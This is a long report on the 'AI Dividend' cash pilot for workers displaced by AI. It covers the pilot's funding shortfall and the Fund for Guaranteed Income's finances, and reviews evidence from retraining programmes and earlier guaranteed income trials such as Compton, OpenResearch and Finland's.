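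Trainees from highly exposed occupations, such as customer service and office clerking, earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, a gain of about 14%. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, or 29% less. Highly exposed occupations include ordinary office jobs as well as AI engineering.

In a revised version of their paper with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain from training for workers from exposed occupations had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the rise to workers moving into less exposed jobs. At $3,000 a quarter, training would add as much to a worker's income in a year as the full AI Dividend pays.

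These numbers are encouraging, but they may be too high for people looking for work in 2026. In the first version of the study, the gains came mostly from years when employers were desperate for staff. But an earlier review by David Card and colleagues, covering more than 200 evaluations, suggested that such programmes do better when jobs are scarce, so economists don't agree on whether a weak job market makes them more or less effective. Caseworkers also decided who got training and may have picked people with better prospects, which would inflate the numbers.

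*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic. It covers over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and concludes that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many participants returned to their old field. Where wages recovered, part of the gain may have been an ordinary rebound from an unusually bad year.

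The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hyman and colleagues counted only about 1.7 million spells of occupational training over a longer period, so most of the 23 million records must be for people who received lighter help. DeepMind's measure is also based on routine tasks, while Hyman and colleagues base theirs on what machine learning can do. The most likely explanation is that occupational training can help people change direction, but most people in the system get little of it.

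### Cash, services or both

Few trials have separated the effects of cash from those of services. The largest American one took place in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, with about 4,800 families. Researchers randomly assigned families to be offered a guaranteed income, job counselling with or without money for courses, both, or neither. People offered money for courses took more courses but did not earn more afterwards, and some groups earned less. Analysts suspected that the counsellors, who had instructions not to steer anyone, had let people choose unrealistic careers.

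A more recent trial in Rwanda compared giving young people a training course with giving them its cost in cash. Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce Readiness Program*, found that the training increased hours of work, savings and well-being. Cash of the same value had these benefits and also raised income and consumption. Another group received both, with little sign that the combination achieved more than the sum of the separate effects. Most of these young people could use cash to start a small business, which is harder for an unemployed programmer with rent to pay in an American city.

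Year Up, an American programme for people aged 18 to 24, shows that combining cash with training and other support can work well. Participants get a stipend during six months of training and a six-month internship with a large employer. In a trial with 2,544 people, David Fein and Jill Hamadyk (2018) reported in *Bridging the Opportunity Divide for Low-Income Youth* that the programme raised quarterly earnings by 53% soon after it ended. But Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, and no group in the trial received only the stipend or only the training. The internships may well have mattered more than the stipend or the training.

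No trial shows that adding services to cash helps displaced US office workers more than cash alone. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) nevertheless recommends providing compensation and help with adjustment together. This is reasonable when training takes months, because people who can't pay their rent will drop out.

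Paying for services would reduce the number of people the pilot could support. WorkAdvance spent roughly $5,200 to $6,700 per person. If the AI Dividend spent $6,000 per person on training, its $300,000 would support about 16 people for a year instead of 25. Volunteer mentors would cost much less, but they are harder to rely on every week.

Cash alone is probably best for someone who has marketable skills and mainly needs time. A laid-off engineer with savings might want only the mentor and the introductions. Both make sense for a person like Grey, provided there is a job at the end. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, argued for a similar choice in TAA. It wanted to let workers choose between training with proven results and help finding a job, without having to retrain to get the most generous benefits.

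### Training for vacancies that are disappearing

Even good mentoring can't create vacancies, so critics could reasonably object that the AI Dividend is preparing people for jobs that employers no longer offer. Cort's team supplied much of the evidence for this objection in their January application, which cites a 71% fall in software job postings on Indeed since February 2022.

If the number of junior jobs is fixed, a mentor who gets one participant hired may only displace another applicant. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France by varying the share of young, educated jobseekers offered intensive help across 235 local areas (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). Jobseekers with the help found stable work faster, but their advantage faded and came partly at the expense of those without it. This displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce.

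Cort told Business Insider that employers want more senior people who know how to use AI, even as junior roles disappear. Her team therefore wants to train "forward-deployed" engineers, who work directly with a client to fit AI tools to its needs. They also hope to create work themselves through a cooperative that would sell software to city governments in Tulsa and New York.

This idea has some merit. Hyman and colleagues ranked occupations by how well people moved from them into better-paid, more AI-intensive work, and computing was near the top. But those people already had experience, and a beginner who has finished one chatbot still has very little. The cooperative also had no contracts in January.

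Cort has also accepted that some participants may have to leave tech for health care or a skilled trade, Moneywise reported. This fits the finding that exposed workers gain more by moving to less exposed work. In San Antonio, Project QUEST supports low-income adults through college courses that lead mostly to health care jobs. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott ran a randomised trial of the programme and found little or no gain in earnings in the first years, while people were studying, but a gain of about $5,000 a year by the sixth. Six to 12 months of payments would cover only the start of training like this.

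### Early signs of failure

Low attendance would be the first warning that the sessions aren't working. If the payments really are unconditional, participants lose no money by staying away, so attendance is a fairly good measure of whether they find the sessions useful. The organisers should ask people why they miss sessions. Someone driving for a delivery app at nine in the morning needs more money or a later meeting, while someone who finds the material too basic needs a different mentor.

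A second sign is finished projects that don't lead to interviews. Grey got two interviews from several hundred applications, which gives a rough baseline. If he does no better after adding the chatbot to his résumé, employers either don't value the project or have no junior jobs to fill. More projects would not help in either case. The organisers could show the work to a few hiring managers before participants spend months on it, and start discussing other careers sooner.

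Even job placements can be misleading. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan point out in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005) that most of the income displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next jobs rather than time out of work. A simple count of placements would treat an engineer who goes from $100,000 to $45,000 as a success. For people who have had no tech job, or only a short contract like Grey's, a better comparison is pay in their earlier occupation, which for Grey is trucking.

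The kind of job people find also matters. Park (2011), in *Does Occupational Training by the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Really Help Reemployment?*, judged training by whether people found work in the occupation they had trained for. If most of the AI Dividend's participants find work in warehouses or shops, the software training will have had little to do with their getting those jobs, though the cash may have kept them housed while they looked.

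## Raising the money, from $300,000 towards $3 million

The AI Dividend started with $300,000, and its organisers hoped to pay out $3 million in 2026. They planned to raise the difference by pressing the major AI companies to contribute. By early December 2026, no report had named a company that gave money or refused to. The organisers may have raised more privately, but they do not appear to have published a new total.

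### Where the first money came from

The organisers have not named the donors behind the $300,000. At the launch, AI Coachella Valley reported that the Fund for Guaranteed Income was asking companies including Anthropic for money, and that no major AI company had publicly committed any. The $300,000 probably came from other sources, perhaps a foundation, a few wealthy individuals or the Fund's own reserves.

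According to Gizmodo, the $3 million was only a target and depended on the companies' help. Business Insider used firmer wording in May, but its article still gives $300,000 as the initial funding and names no new donor, so it doesn't show that the organisers had secured the money. The article also allows more time, with the programme paying out $3 million over one year rather than during 2026. If that year starts with the first payments, it ends in March 2027.

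In October, 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese overview of plans for sharing the gains from AI, still described the pilot as about $1,000 a month for a year and gave no total. The lack of news is hard to interpret, because companies that ignore an appeal don't announce it and some donors ask for anonymity.

### How many people the money can pay

A full year costs $12,000 a person. The figures below leave out staff, software and mentoring.

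| Money for payments | Payments per person | People it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 12 | 25 |
| $300,000 | 6 | 50 |
| $600,000 | 12 | 50 |
| $3 million | 12 | 250 |
| $3 million | 10 (late March to December 2026) | 300 |

The terms reported in May were close to six months for 50 people, although the organisers have not said that money was the reason for those terms. If all 50 had joined in late March on the full stipend, the account would have been empty after the August payment.

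To meet its 2026 target of paying out $3 million by December, the pilot needed 300 recipients from the first month, but it had at most 50. By late May it could have spent no more than $150,000 on payments. Paying out the remaining $2.85 million between June and December would have required about 407 recipients, all starting in June.

If the organisers had instead admitted the same number of people every month from March to December, the average recipient would have received only 5.5 payments by the end of the year. They would have needed about 545 people to reach $3 million, and if they had promised each person 12 months of payments, they would have owed another $3.5 million in 2027.

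### The Fund's accounts

The Fund has handled sums like this before. In 2024 it paid $3.4 million in cash to individuals, according to the tax filing on Siviq. But governments supplied $3.4 million of the $4.8 million it received in grants and donations that year, and all other donors together gave about $1.4 million. The AI Dividend is still $2.7 million short of its target, nearly twice what those other donors gave. The Fund had six employees in 2024 and spent about $42,000 on fundraising.

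Outsiders can trace only some of its private money. Cause IQ lists past grants of $2.4 million from the Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund, about $1.25 million from the nonprofit Rising Communities and $170,000 from the National Philanthropic Trust. Donors put money into accounts managed by Fidelity's charity or the Trust, take the tax deduction and later recommend which charities should get the money. Public records name the account's manager but not the donor, so an AI executive could support the AI Dividend this way without outsiders knowing.

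Whether the Fund's overhead is low or substantial depends on what counts as overhead. In 2024, about 8% of its spending went on management and fundraising, and another 22% went on programme staff, IT and other running costs, including depreciation of what is presumably its payment software. The remaining 70% was cash for individuals. The cash share was slightly higher in 2023, at about 74%, based on the $3.7 million in grants listed in the Fund's tax return (*Form 990*), filed under the abbreviated name F4GI.

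At the 2024 ratio, $300,000 would leave about $211,000 for recipients, enough to pay 17 people for a year. Paying out $3 million would take about $4.3 million. The share reaching recipients might be higher for the AI Dividend, because the Fund has already built its payment system, or lower, because assessing and mentoring people individually takes a lot of staff time. In January, Cort's team budgeted $250,000 for the first year of its own project. If running the pilot cost as much, only $50,000 of the $300,000 would be left, enough to pay 50 people for one month. The organisers presumably cover at least some of their costs from other sources.

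They may also have savings to draw on. The Fund held $8 million in cash at the end of 2024, but its liabilities included about $3.6 million in government advances and money it was passing on for others. Its net assets were $5.1 million, which on paper would have covered the whole $3 million. The figures don't show how much of that donors had given for other purposes, or how much was left by the time the pilot began.

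The Fund's tax return for 2026 isn't due until May 2027, and the public copy doesn't have to name donors. The return could show whether the Fund's total income rose, but perhaps not how much of any increase was for the AI Dividend.

### What AI companies have funded instead

AI companies have put far more than $3 million into programmes about AI and work. Most of that money pays for research, for jobs or for helping charities use AI.

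The best match for the AI Dividend is a $200 million research fund that Anthropic announced in June 2026. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists unconditional income pilots among the projects the fund would pay for, so the fund could clearly support cash payments to individuals. The agenda also mentions packages that combine income support with retraining and job search, and relief for people who have exhausted unemployment insurance (UI) or never qualified for it, which describes many of the AI Dividend's first recipients.

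In its present form, the AI Dividend would still have trouble getting this money. Anthropic plans mainly to make grants of $5 million to $30 million and will not directly fund anything below $1 million. For income pilots, it wants longer-lasting payments that people can live on, but the AI Dividend pays about two thirds of a median rent for at most a year. Applicants must be universities, research organisations or nonprofits with a record of running field experiments at scale. The Fund could cite the Compton Pledge, but it would probably need a research partner and a plan for several hundred recipients. A $5 million grant would pay about 417 people for a year before overhead.

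Anthropic says it is interested in partners that could scale up effective small pilots. The organisers would have to show that their pilot was effective, which would give them a reason to collect good data on their first 50 recipients. But Anthropic published the agenda only in late July, when people who had joined in March on six-month terms had one or two payments left.

Anthropic is also spending $150 million on a national fellowship for early-career workers, called the Claude Corps, Fortune (2026) reported. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune that the company pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits. The grants to hosts alone come to at least $4 million, more than the AI Dividend's organisers hoped to pay out in a year. A fellowship could help a new graduate more than $1,000 a month would, because it is a job. But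 it doesn't help anyone who isn't selected, and the free credits also bring Anthropic new users.

OpenAI's main programme of this kind is the People-First AI Fund, which has $50 million for nonprofits and community groups. Applications for the first grants opened in September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Any US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status can apply, including the Fund for Guaranteed Income. OpenAI says it is interested in cooperatives and other arrangements that put workers' needs first, which sounds closer to the software cooperative that Cort's team wants to set up than to monthly payments. Each charity can apply only once, so it should ask beforehand whether it could pass the money on to individuals as cash.

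A much larger source of money may be on the way. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit (Cellini, 2026, *A Share of the Rent*). Labour-market shocks are to be one of the fund's priorities, but shareholders had not yet approved the plan when 凤凰网 wrote about it later that week. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. Neither offer helps the AI Dividend immediately, because recipients need cash for rent every month and somebody would first have to sell the shares or borrow against them.

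### The AI Pledge for Humanity

Scott Santens, who campaigns for universal basic income (UBI), has tried to raise donations from individuals who benefit from AI. Explaining why he launched the AI Pledge for Humanity, he complained that tech leaders often praise basic income but rarely fund it. He named a few exceptions, including Sam Altman, who funded a cash trial, and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, who gave tens of millions of dollars to pilots and research between 2020 and 2023.

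The AI Pledge for Humanity has more than 1,000 signers, but signing alone doesn't commit them to any particular sum. Founding signatories, who are listed separately, have promised to share some of their income or wealth, and each can choose the amount and the organisation, according to the pledge's sign-up page. There appears to be no shared fund from which the AI Dividend could request a grant.

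Raising the missing $2.7 million from signers also looks difficult, since 1,000 of them would have to give $2,700 each to this one programme. The pledge calls for a permanent income for everybody, so many signers may prefer to support campaigns for that. A few rich signers could give the whole sum, but no such gift to the AI Dividend is on record.

### Whether AI companies should pay

One argument for asking the companies for money, made in the pledge, is that everyone helped to make AI. Developers trained their models on other people's writing, pictures and music, and built on taxpayer-funded research. But if everyone contributed, everyone should get a share, and it is unclear why the first $3 million should go to 250 people who lost work.

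Compensation is a better argument for this particular programme. A company that profits from replacing workers could reasonably bear some of their losses. But employers profit as well as AI developers. An employer that replaces a customer service worker on the median wage saves $44,770 a year and pays the developer a fee that is presumably much smaller. By that reasoning, the organisers should also be asking banks, retailers and call-centre companies for money, but no report mentions that they have.

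Gifts are also practical, because a company can approve one in weeks, while a new tax could take years. The AI Dividend's $3 million target is tiny by the industry's standards. In June, private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, about 280,000 times as much. A valuation isn't cash, and 凤凰网 notes that the leading AI companies still make little profit or lose money. But they have found hundreds of millions of dollars for other programmes, so they could afford this one.

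Critics can object that a gift so small mostly earns the donor goodwill. Fortune observed that if OpenAI donated a small stake before its stock market listing, it would give up relatively little and gain a lot politically. A cash gift to the AI Dividend would be cheaper still, and reporters could interview grateful recipients. That is no reason for someone behind on rent to turn the money down, but it becomes a problem if politicians treat the gift as a substitute for a proper public programme. Cellini has a similar worry about October's share offers, which he compares to landowners offering their tenants something that still leaves them tenants.

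Donors' influence over the programme is a more immediate danger. A gift from Anthropic would come from the maker of Claude, one of the tools Cort blames for the shortage of beginners' jobs facing her students. Even without instructions from a donor, the organisers might talk more about participants who had retrained for AI work and less about those still unemployed. What We Will could also become slower to criticise companies that pay for its members' stipends. The risk depends largely on who controls the money, and Anthropic's planned 5% fund would be run through a company that Anthropic wholly owns rather than an independent charity.

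Donors can also stop giving whenever they like. Within about a year, Anthropic switched its programme from many small grants to large ones because it found the small ones hard to manage. A project that had counted on another small grant would have had to look elsewhere, even if it had done nothing wrong. Altman paid for a large cash trial, but Business Insider reports that he no longer thinks UBI is a good plan.

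In *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Windfall Trust asks whether Anthropic's promise to contribute its fair share is credible, and suggests that sharing equity when the company goes public would be a good test. The October announcement is a partial answer. If shareholders approve it, the company will have committed something of value, though it will still control the fund.

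For a pilot of 50 or even 250 people, the organisers could accept company money fairly safely if the donor paid the whole sum in advance and had no say over who gets in or what the organisers publish. They should name the donor and publish the agreement. Several company donors would be better than one, because losing any one of them would matter less.

Company gifts would still not be a good basis for a permanent safety net. If Anthropic spent its entire $200 million research fund on payments of $12,000, it could support about 16,700 people for one year. Employers blamed AI for more than eight times that many job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxes to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

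### Promising only money already in the bank

Before a programme announces that it is short of money, it may give new participants shorter terms than earlier ones, pay late or pay less than it promised, and eventually end payments early. A waiting list is weak evidence of a shortage, since any pilot with 50 places will probably have more applicants than it can take. A more worrying sign is that participants finish their terms and nobody from the list replaces them.

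The AI Dividend's shorter terms could be a sign of a shortage, but there are no reports of payments to anyone ending early.

Ending payments early does more harm than promising less at the start. Suppose a participant expects 12 monthly payments and begins a nine-month course in April. If the payments stop after September, she may have to drop out three months before she qualifies. If the organisers had told her in April that she would get six payments, she could have chosen a shorter course or kept looking for work.

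The organisers can prevent this by setting aside everything they have promised a person before she joins. The number of places is then

places = (money in hand − running costs) / (monthly payment × months promised).

If the pilot has $300,000 and needs, say, $60,000 for running costs, it can pay 20 people the full rate for a year, or 40 people for six months. A company's promise shouldn't count as money in hand until the company has paid or signed a binding agreement.

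Under this rule, money for someone's twelfth payment sits in the bank for months while another applicant may be losing her home. If a large gift arrives in the summer, holding that money back will have been unnecessary. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee everyone six months of payments, reserve the full amount for them, and extend everyone's term equally if more money comes in, whether or not they have found work.

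The Fund should find the bookkeeping familiar, since it already holds money on behalf of other programmes. Each month it could publish how much it has raised for the AI Dividend, how much it has reserved for current participants and how much it has paid out. Applicants could then judge their chances of a place, and donors would know that each further $12,000 pays for one more participant for a year.

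## What earlier cash trials found

The AI Dividend has no published results, so anyone deciding whether to fund or copy it has to look at earlier trials. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counted at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025. Those pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people.

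The most informative trials chose recipients by lottery and followed a control group of similar people who didn't get the payment. But nearly all enrolled people on the basis of low income rather than job loss. A family that has lived on $20,000 a year for a decade may use $1,000 a month differently from a programmer who was earning $100,000 last spring.

### The Compton Pledge

The Fund for Guaranteed Income has already taken part in one large randomised trial, the Compton Pledge. Starting in February 2021, 695 low-income households chosen by lottery received an average of about $500 a month for two years. Monthly payments ranged from $300 to $600, depending on family size. Another 1,402 eligible households received nothing and served as the control group.

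Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*, surveyed recipients and a control group after 18 months, while payments were continuing. The two groups worked almost exactly the same number of hours a week. Recipients were 5 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The results for income were less encouraging. Excluding the payments, recipient households had $333 a month less than the control group, a difference of about 10%. Incomes rose in both groups as the economy reopened after the pandemic, but they rose less for recipients. Counting the payments, which averaged about $450 a month, recipient households had only $92 a month more than the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

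Surprisingly, recipients also spent $302 a month less than the control group, not counting large purchases such as cars, even though they had been given money. The researchers think they were paying down debt and saving for big purchases. They calculate that the extra $92 a month of income and the $302 of lower spending would have freed up $7,092 over 18 months. But the estimated gain in net worth was only $2,498, and that figure is very uncertain, so the explanation accounts for only about a third of the money.

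The clearest benefit was in housing. Recipients thought they were much less likely to face eviction, and they scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on an index of housing security, enough to move a typical household from the middle of the control group to about the 61st percentile. The researchers found no significant improvement in psychological well-being, financial security or food security.

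People who had worked less than 20 hours a week when the trial began reacted differently from the rest. The payments made them 13 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Single mothers worked about six more hours a week, though this estimate is less certain. The part-time result could matter for the AI Dividend because some of its participants, like Dean Grey, had been getting by on gig work. If the cash lets a would-be programmer give up delivery driving to study, the organisers would probably count that as a success.

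The trial also tested how often to pay. Half of the recipients got money twice a month and the other half got the same total in payments every three months. Those paid twice a month owed $1,074 less on their credit cards than the control group and reported owning cars worth more, perhaps because small, regular sums fit monthly instalments. They also had somewhat better food security than people paid quarterly. These results modestly support paying the AI Dividend monthly.

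### The Long Beach Pledge

The Fund's next trial, in nearby Long Beach, lasted 12 months, the same as the AI Dividend's original term. Families at or below the federal poverty line received $500 a month. The city paid 250 of them from May 2023 and another 200 from March 2024, according to the City of Long Beach's *Special Reports & Publications*. The Fund checked eligibility and made the random assignments, and researchers at the local state university studied the single parents.

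For the 2023 group, *Long Beach Pledge* (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf, 2024) compared 174 recipients with 79 parents in a control group and found no significant difference in employment or hours. Halfway through, recipients reported less stress, less pain and less worry about rent, but much of this had faded two months after the last payment. The effect on food lasted longer. At the two-month mark, 45% of former recipients said they had cut the size of meals in the previous six months, against 67% of the control group.

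The trial was too small to support the researchers' claim that it is "clear" the money did not discourage people from working. Only about half of the parents, roughly 130 people, answered the last survey, and a trial of that size could easily miss a substantial fall in employment. The evidence of higher pay is even weaker. The researchers report a significant increase in earnings from work for 3.2% of recipients and nobody in the control group, but that 3.2% is only three people if about half of the recipients answered.

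The second *Long Beach Pledge* report (Mileva, Woodward and Zentgraf, 2025) covers the 2024 group, which had a larger control group and weaker results. It found no significant effect on food or housing security. At six months, 27% of recipients said their debts had shrunk, compared with 7% of the control group. Two months after the payments ended, the figures were 17% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance.

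The most convincing result from 2024 is the improvement in mental health. After the programme, the share of recipients who felt depressed or hopeless most of the time was 17 points lower than in the control group, even though recipients had reported more hopelessness and anxiety than the control group before the payments began. Other differences are harder to attribute to the payments. For example, recipients already had healthier teeth at the start.

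The *Long Beach Pledge Study*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry (economists' public register of trials), listed employment among its secondary outcomes. The final report on the 2024 group gives no result for employment.

Parents in both groups told interviewers that the end of the payments was hard. Some in the 2024 group had fallen behind on rent, gas or electricity again within two months. AI Dividend recipients on six-month terms who still had no job in autumn 2026 may have had the same experience.

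### The OpenResearch study

In 2016, Sam Altman offered to fund what became the largest recent American trial. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments through the nonprofit OpenResearch, according to *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* (University of Toronto Department of Economics). From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month, the AI Dividend's full rate. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys.

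Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. The average household income was about $29,900 a year, which the payments raised by 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had jobs.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, reported the main results, which they revised in January 2026:

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the payments |
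|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | 4.1 points lower |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
| Own income per year, without the payments | $33,500 | $1,800 lower |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | $284 higher |
| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |
| Job applications in the past three months | 5.5 | 0.8 fewer |

Recipients' partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. For every dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Including the payments, recipient households still had roughly $8,200 a year more than households in the control group.

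Older articles often report that the payments lowered employment by 2 percentage points, the estimate in the first version of the paper, from July 2024. The current estimate uses both surveys and the earnings records that employers file with state unemployment agencies. The fall is 2.3 points in the surveys alone and 6.6 points in the earnings records alone. The earnings records miss much contract and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into such work.

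Cash recipients were more likely to be applying for work, but they applied to fewer places. The researchers found no overall improvement in job quality across 35 measures, from hourly pay to treatment by the boss. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour.

Recipients were happier, less stressed and more food secure in the first year, but these gains then disappeared. Their physical health did not improve measurably at any point. Vivalt and colleagues point out that they might have reached different conclusions about well-being if they had followed people for only one year. The AI Dividend lasts a year at most, so a survey in month six or 12 would measure mood when the effect was probably near its peak.

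It is too early to say how recipients fared in the long run. In the official records, the employment gap narrowed after the payments ended and was no longer statistically significant. By July 2026 the team had filed a *Supplemental Analysis Plan for Post-Transfer Outcomes* with the AEA RCT Registry but does not appear to have published the results.

### Stockton

Stockton, California, made guaranteed income famous in the United States. In 2019 it began paying 125 people $500 a month for two years, according to The Nation's *LA's Grand Experiment in UBI*. Recipients had to live in neighbourhoods with incomes at or below the city's median, but they did not have to be poor or out of work themselves. About 200 other residents formed the control group.

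Stacia West, Amy Castro Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis: SEED's First Year*, reported that the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% in a year, while the control group's share rose from 32% to 37%. Supporters often quote the recipients' 12-point rise, but it was only seven points more than the control group's, a difference equal to about nine of the 125 recipients. At the end of the year, the recipients' share was only three points higher than the control group's, which is well within the range of chance.

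Recipients also reported steadier incomes and less anxiety and depression. These benefits shrank in the second year, when the pandemic disrupted everyone's finances. The researchers thought the cash had helped some people with part-time or irregular jobs take time off for interviews or finish a qualification. Someone who has been unemployed for a year already has the time, so the AI Dividend would have to help in some other way.

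### Finland

Every recipient in Finland's trial was unemployed when it began, so in that respect it is the closest match for the AI Dividend. Kela, the national social insurance agency, picked 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 from those receiving flat-rate unemployment benefits in November 2016. It paid them €560 a month through 2017 and 2018. The control group was everybody else on the same benefits, about 173,000 people. Nobody could volunteer or refuse, so the sample was not skewed toward people who were keen to take part.

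Finland's €560 payment was about the same, after tax, as the benefit it replaced. Recipients were therefore hardly any richer while out of work, but they kept the money if they found a job. The trial tested whether people find work sooner when taking a job no longer means losing their benefit. The AI Dividend differs because it is normally extra money.

In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found that recipients in Finland's basic income trial showed no significant change in days worked during the first year, even though the financial gain from taking a job was much larger. In the second year, recipients worked 78 days, about six more than the control group. But in January 2018 the government introduced stricter rules for people on ordinary benefits, so nobody can say how much of that difference was due to the basic income.

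Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives, scoring 7.3 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.8 for the control group. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the people Kela contacted in the control group answered the survey.

Finland's trial gives some support to the simplest rule for the AI Dividend, which is to keep paying people who find work, because doing so did not make participants any less likely to take jobs. The trial also suggests that better incentives achieve little when something else, such as outdated skills or poor health, is keeping people out of work. Finns with a steady work history usually draw earnings-related benefits from separate funds. The trial excluded people on those benefits, so it included few people like a recently laid-off engineer.

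### The Bay Area and other recent pilots

Cash pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area reached at least 10,000 people between 2019 and 2025, according to an article reposted on Economic Security Project's *In the Media*. The pilots used more than $65 million in public money, plus donations from Google and several foundations. *New York Times* reporters followed people for a year in the Google-funded pilots that paid about $1,300 a month.

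One of the reporters, Eli Tan, told Marketplace about a recipient in Santa Cruz who had a baby son and was enrolled in community college. Within three months of joining the program, she was also supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in after a death in the family. Tan said other families could go out to dinner or take a child to an amusement park, things that don't appear in economic data. He is probably right, but a few families' stories can't show how they would have managed without the money.

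The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) is more useful because it has a control group. The city paid 150 low-income households $1,000 a month for two years. By the end, recipients worked about as many hours as the control group, but fewer had full-time jobs and more worked part-time.

In Oakland, employment among recipients rose from 15% to 26% over an 18-month programme, as Ravani reported in *'It comforted me:' Oakland's guaranteed basic income program ends*. However, this compares recipients only with their own earlier employment rate, while many people were returning to work as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

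The pilot most like the AI Dividend in size and length ended in Brookline, Massachusetts, in the autumn of 2026. It gave 53 people in public or subsidised housing $750 a month for a year, along with coaching. *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that all the participants who had been behind on rent caught up. The account doesn't mention a control group, so it's unclear how many would have caught up without the pilot.

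Ann Arbor's pilot for entrepreneurs and gig workers had mixed results, its researchers said in WDIV Local 4's *Study finds mixed impact from Ann Arbor's guaranteed basic income program* (2026).

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between trials is probably due to chance. Across 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, Corinth and Mayhew found an average increase in employment of 0.8 percentage points. Only four had 500 or more recipients. A plain average gives a trial with 50 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000, even though a few chance hires could move the smaller trial's result by several points. OpenResearch's estimate deserves far more weight than a plain average gives it.

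Another problem is that many people never answer the surveys. In the OpenResearch study, 96% of participants completed the last main interview, but the figure was 51% in Compton and 46% in Long Beach's 2024 group. People who are evicted or working two jobs are hard to reach, and recipients who feel grateful may be more willing to reply. Response rates in Compton were about equal for the two groups, which helps, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each.

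Those who do answer may also answer untruthfully. In Compton, recipients reported spending less on tobacco than the control group did. The researchers then used a method that conceals each person's answer, and found that recipients were more likely to use tobacco. The OpenResearch results show that surveys and official records can also disagree about work, even though people have no strong reason to lie about a job in an anonymous survey.

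The pandemic overlapped with the second year of Stockton's trial and the first year of both Compton's and OpenResearch's. The Compton researchers say they don't know how much of the lower income in their trial, or in OpenResearch's, was due to people staying home to avoid infection. This is a weaker explanation for OpenResearch's results, which rest mainly on data from 2022 and 2023.

Larger and longer payments may also have larger effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues list several trials that found no effect on employment, including one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year and one that paid new mothers $333 a month. In their own study of the OpenResearch trial, the effect on work grew over time and was clearest in the second and third years. The AI Dividend pays as much per month as OpenResearch did but for no more than a third as long, so its effect on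 work should be smaller.

### The dispute over cash and work

Critics of guaranteed income rely mostly on the OpenResearch study, which they consider the best American trial. They say that recipients, who got $36,000 each, worked less and didn't find better jobs or earn more degrees, and that their partners worked less too. If a government made the same payments to millions of people, these critics argue, the lost output and taxes would add to the cost.

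Supporters dispute that cash reduces work at all. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment", because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if cash had no effect, full-time work would rise in about half of the trials by chance, and the changes in small trials would often be large. The review also mixes randomised trials with less rigorous studies and participants' own accounts. On its *Guaranteed Income* page, the organisation writes that cash increases full-time employment and names Compton among its examples, but the Compton trial found no significant change in work overall.

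A better reply is that people may use the time for something worthwhile. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a progressive think tank, makes this case in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*. Recipients in their 20s in the OpenResearch study worked 1.84 fewer hours a week than the control group but spent 1.08 more hours on higher education. CBPP also notes that the study detected no effect on employment among people in their 30s.

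The age pattern is plausible, and Vivalt and colleagues also mention it. But they say the effects on education were generally not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested. If anything, people in their 30s studied slightly less. CBPP itself adds that the young people who worked less were not necessarily the ones who studied more.

The evidence that recipients swapped paid work for care is weak. Time diaries that participants kept on a phone app rule out even small average increases in time spent on childcare, job search or self-improvement. Most of the freed time went on leisure and on travel other than commuting. Some parents did use it for their children. One mother told the researchers that she cut her hours to look after newborn twins and teach her son to read. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the study, said in an OpenResearch statement that cash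 lets many parents plan for their family's well-being "rather than just survival".

Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices showed how much they valued time away from work. The loss in tax revenue was also low, at about four cents for every dollar paid out, partly because people on low incomes pay little tax on their earnings.

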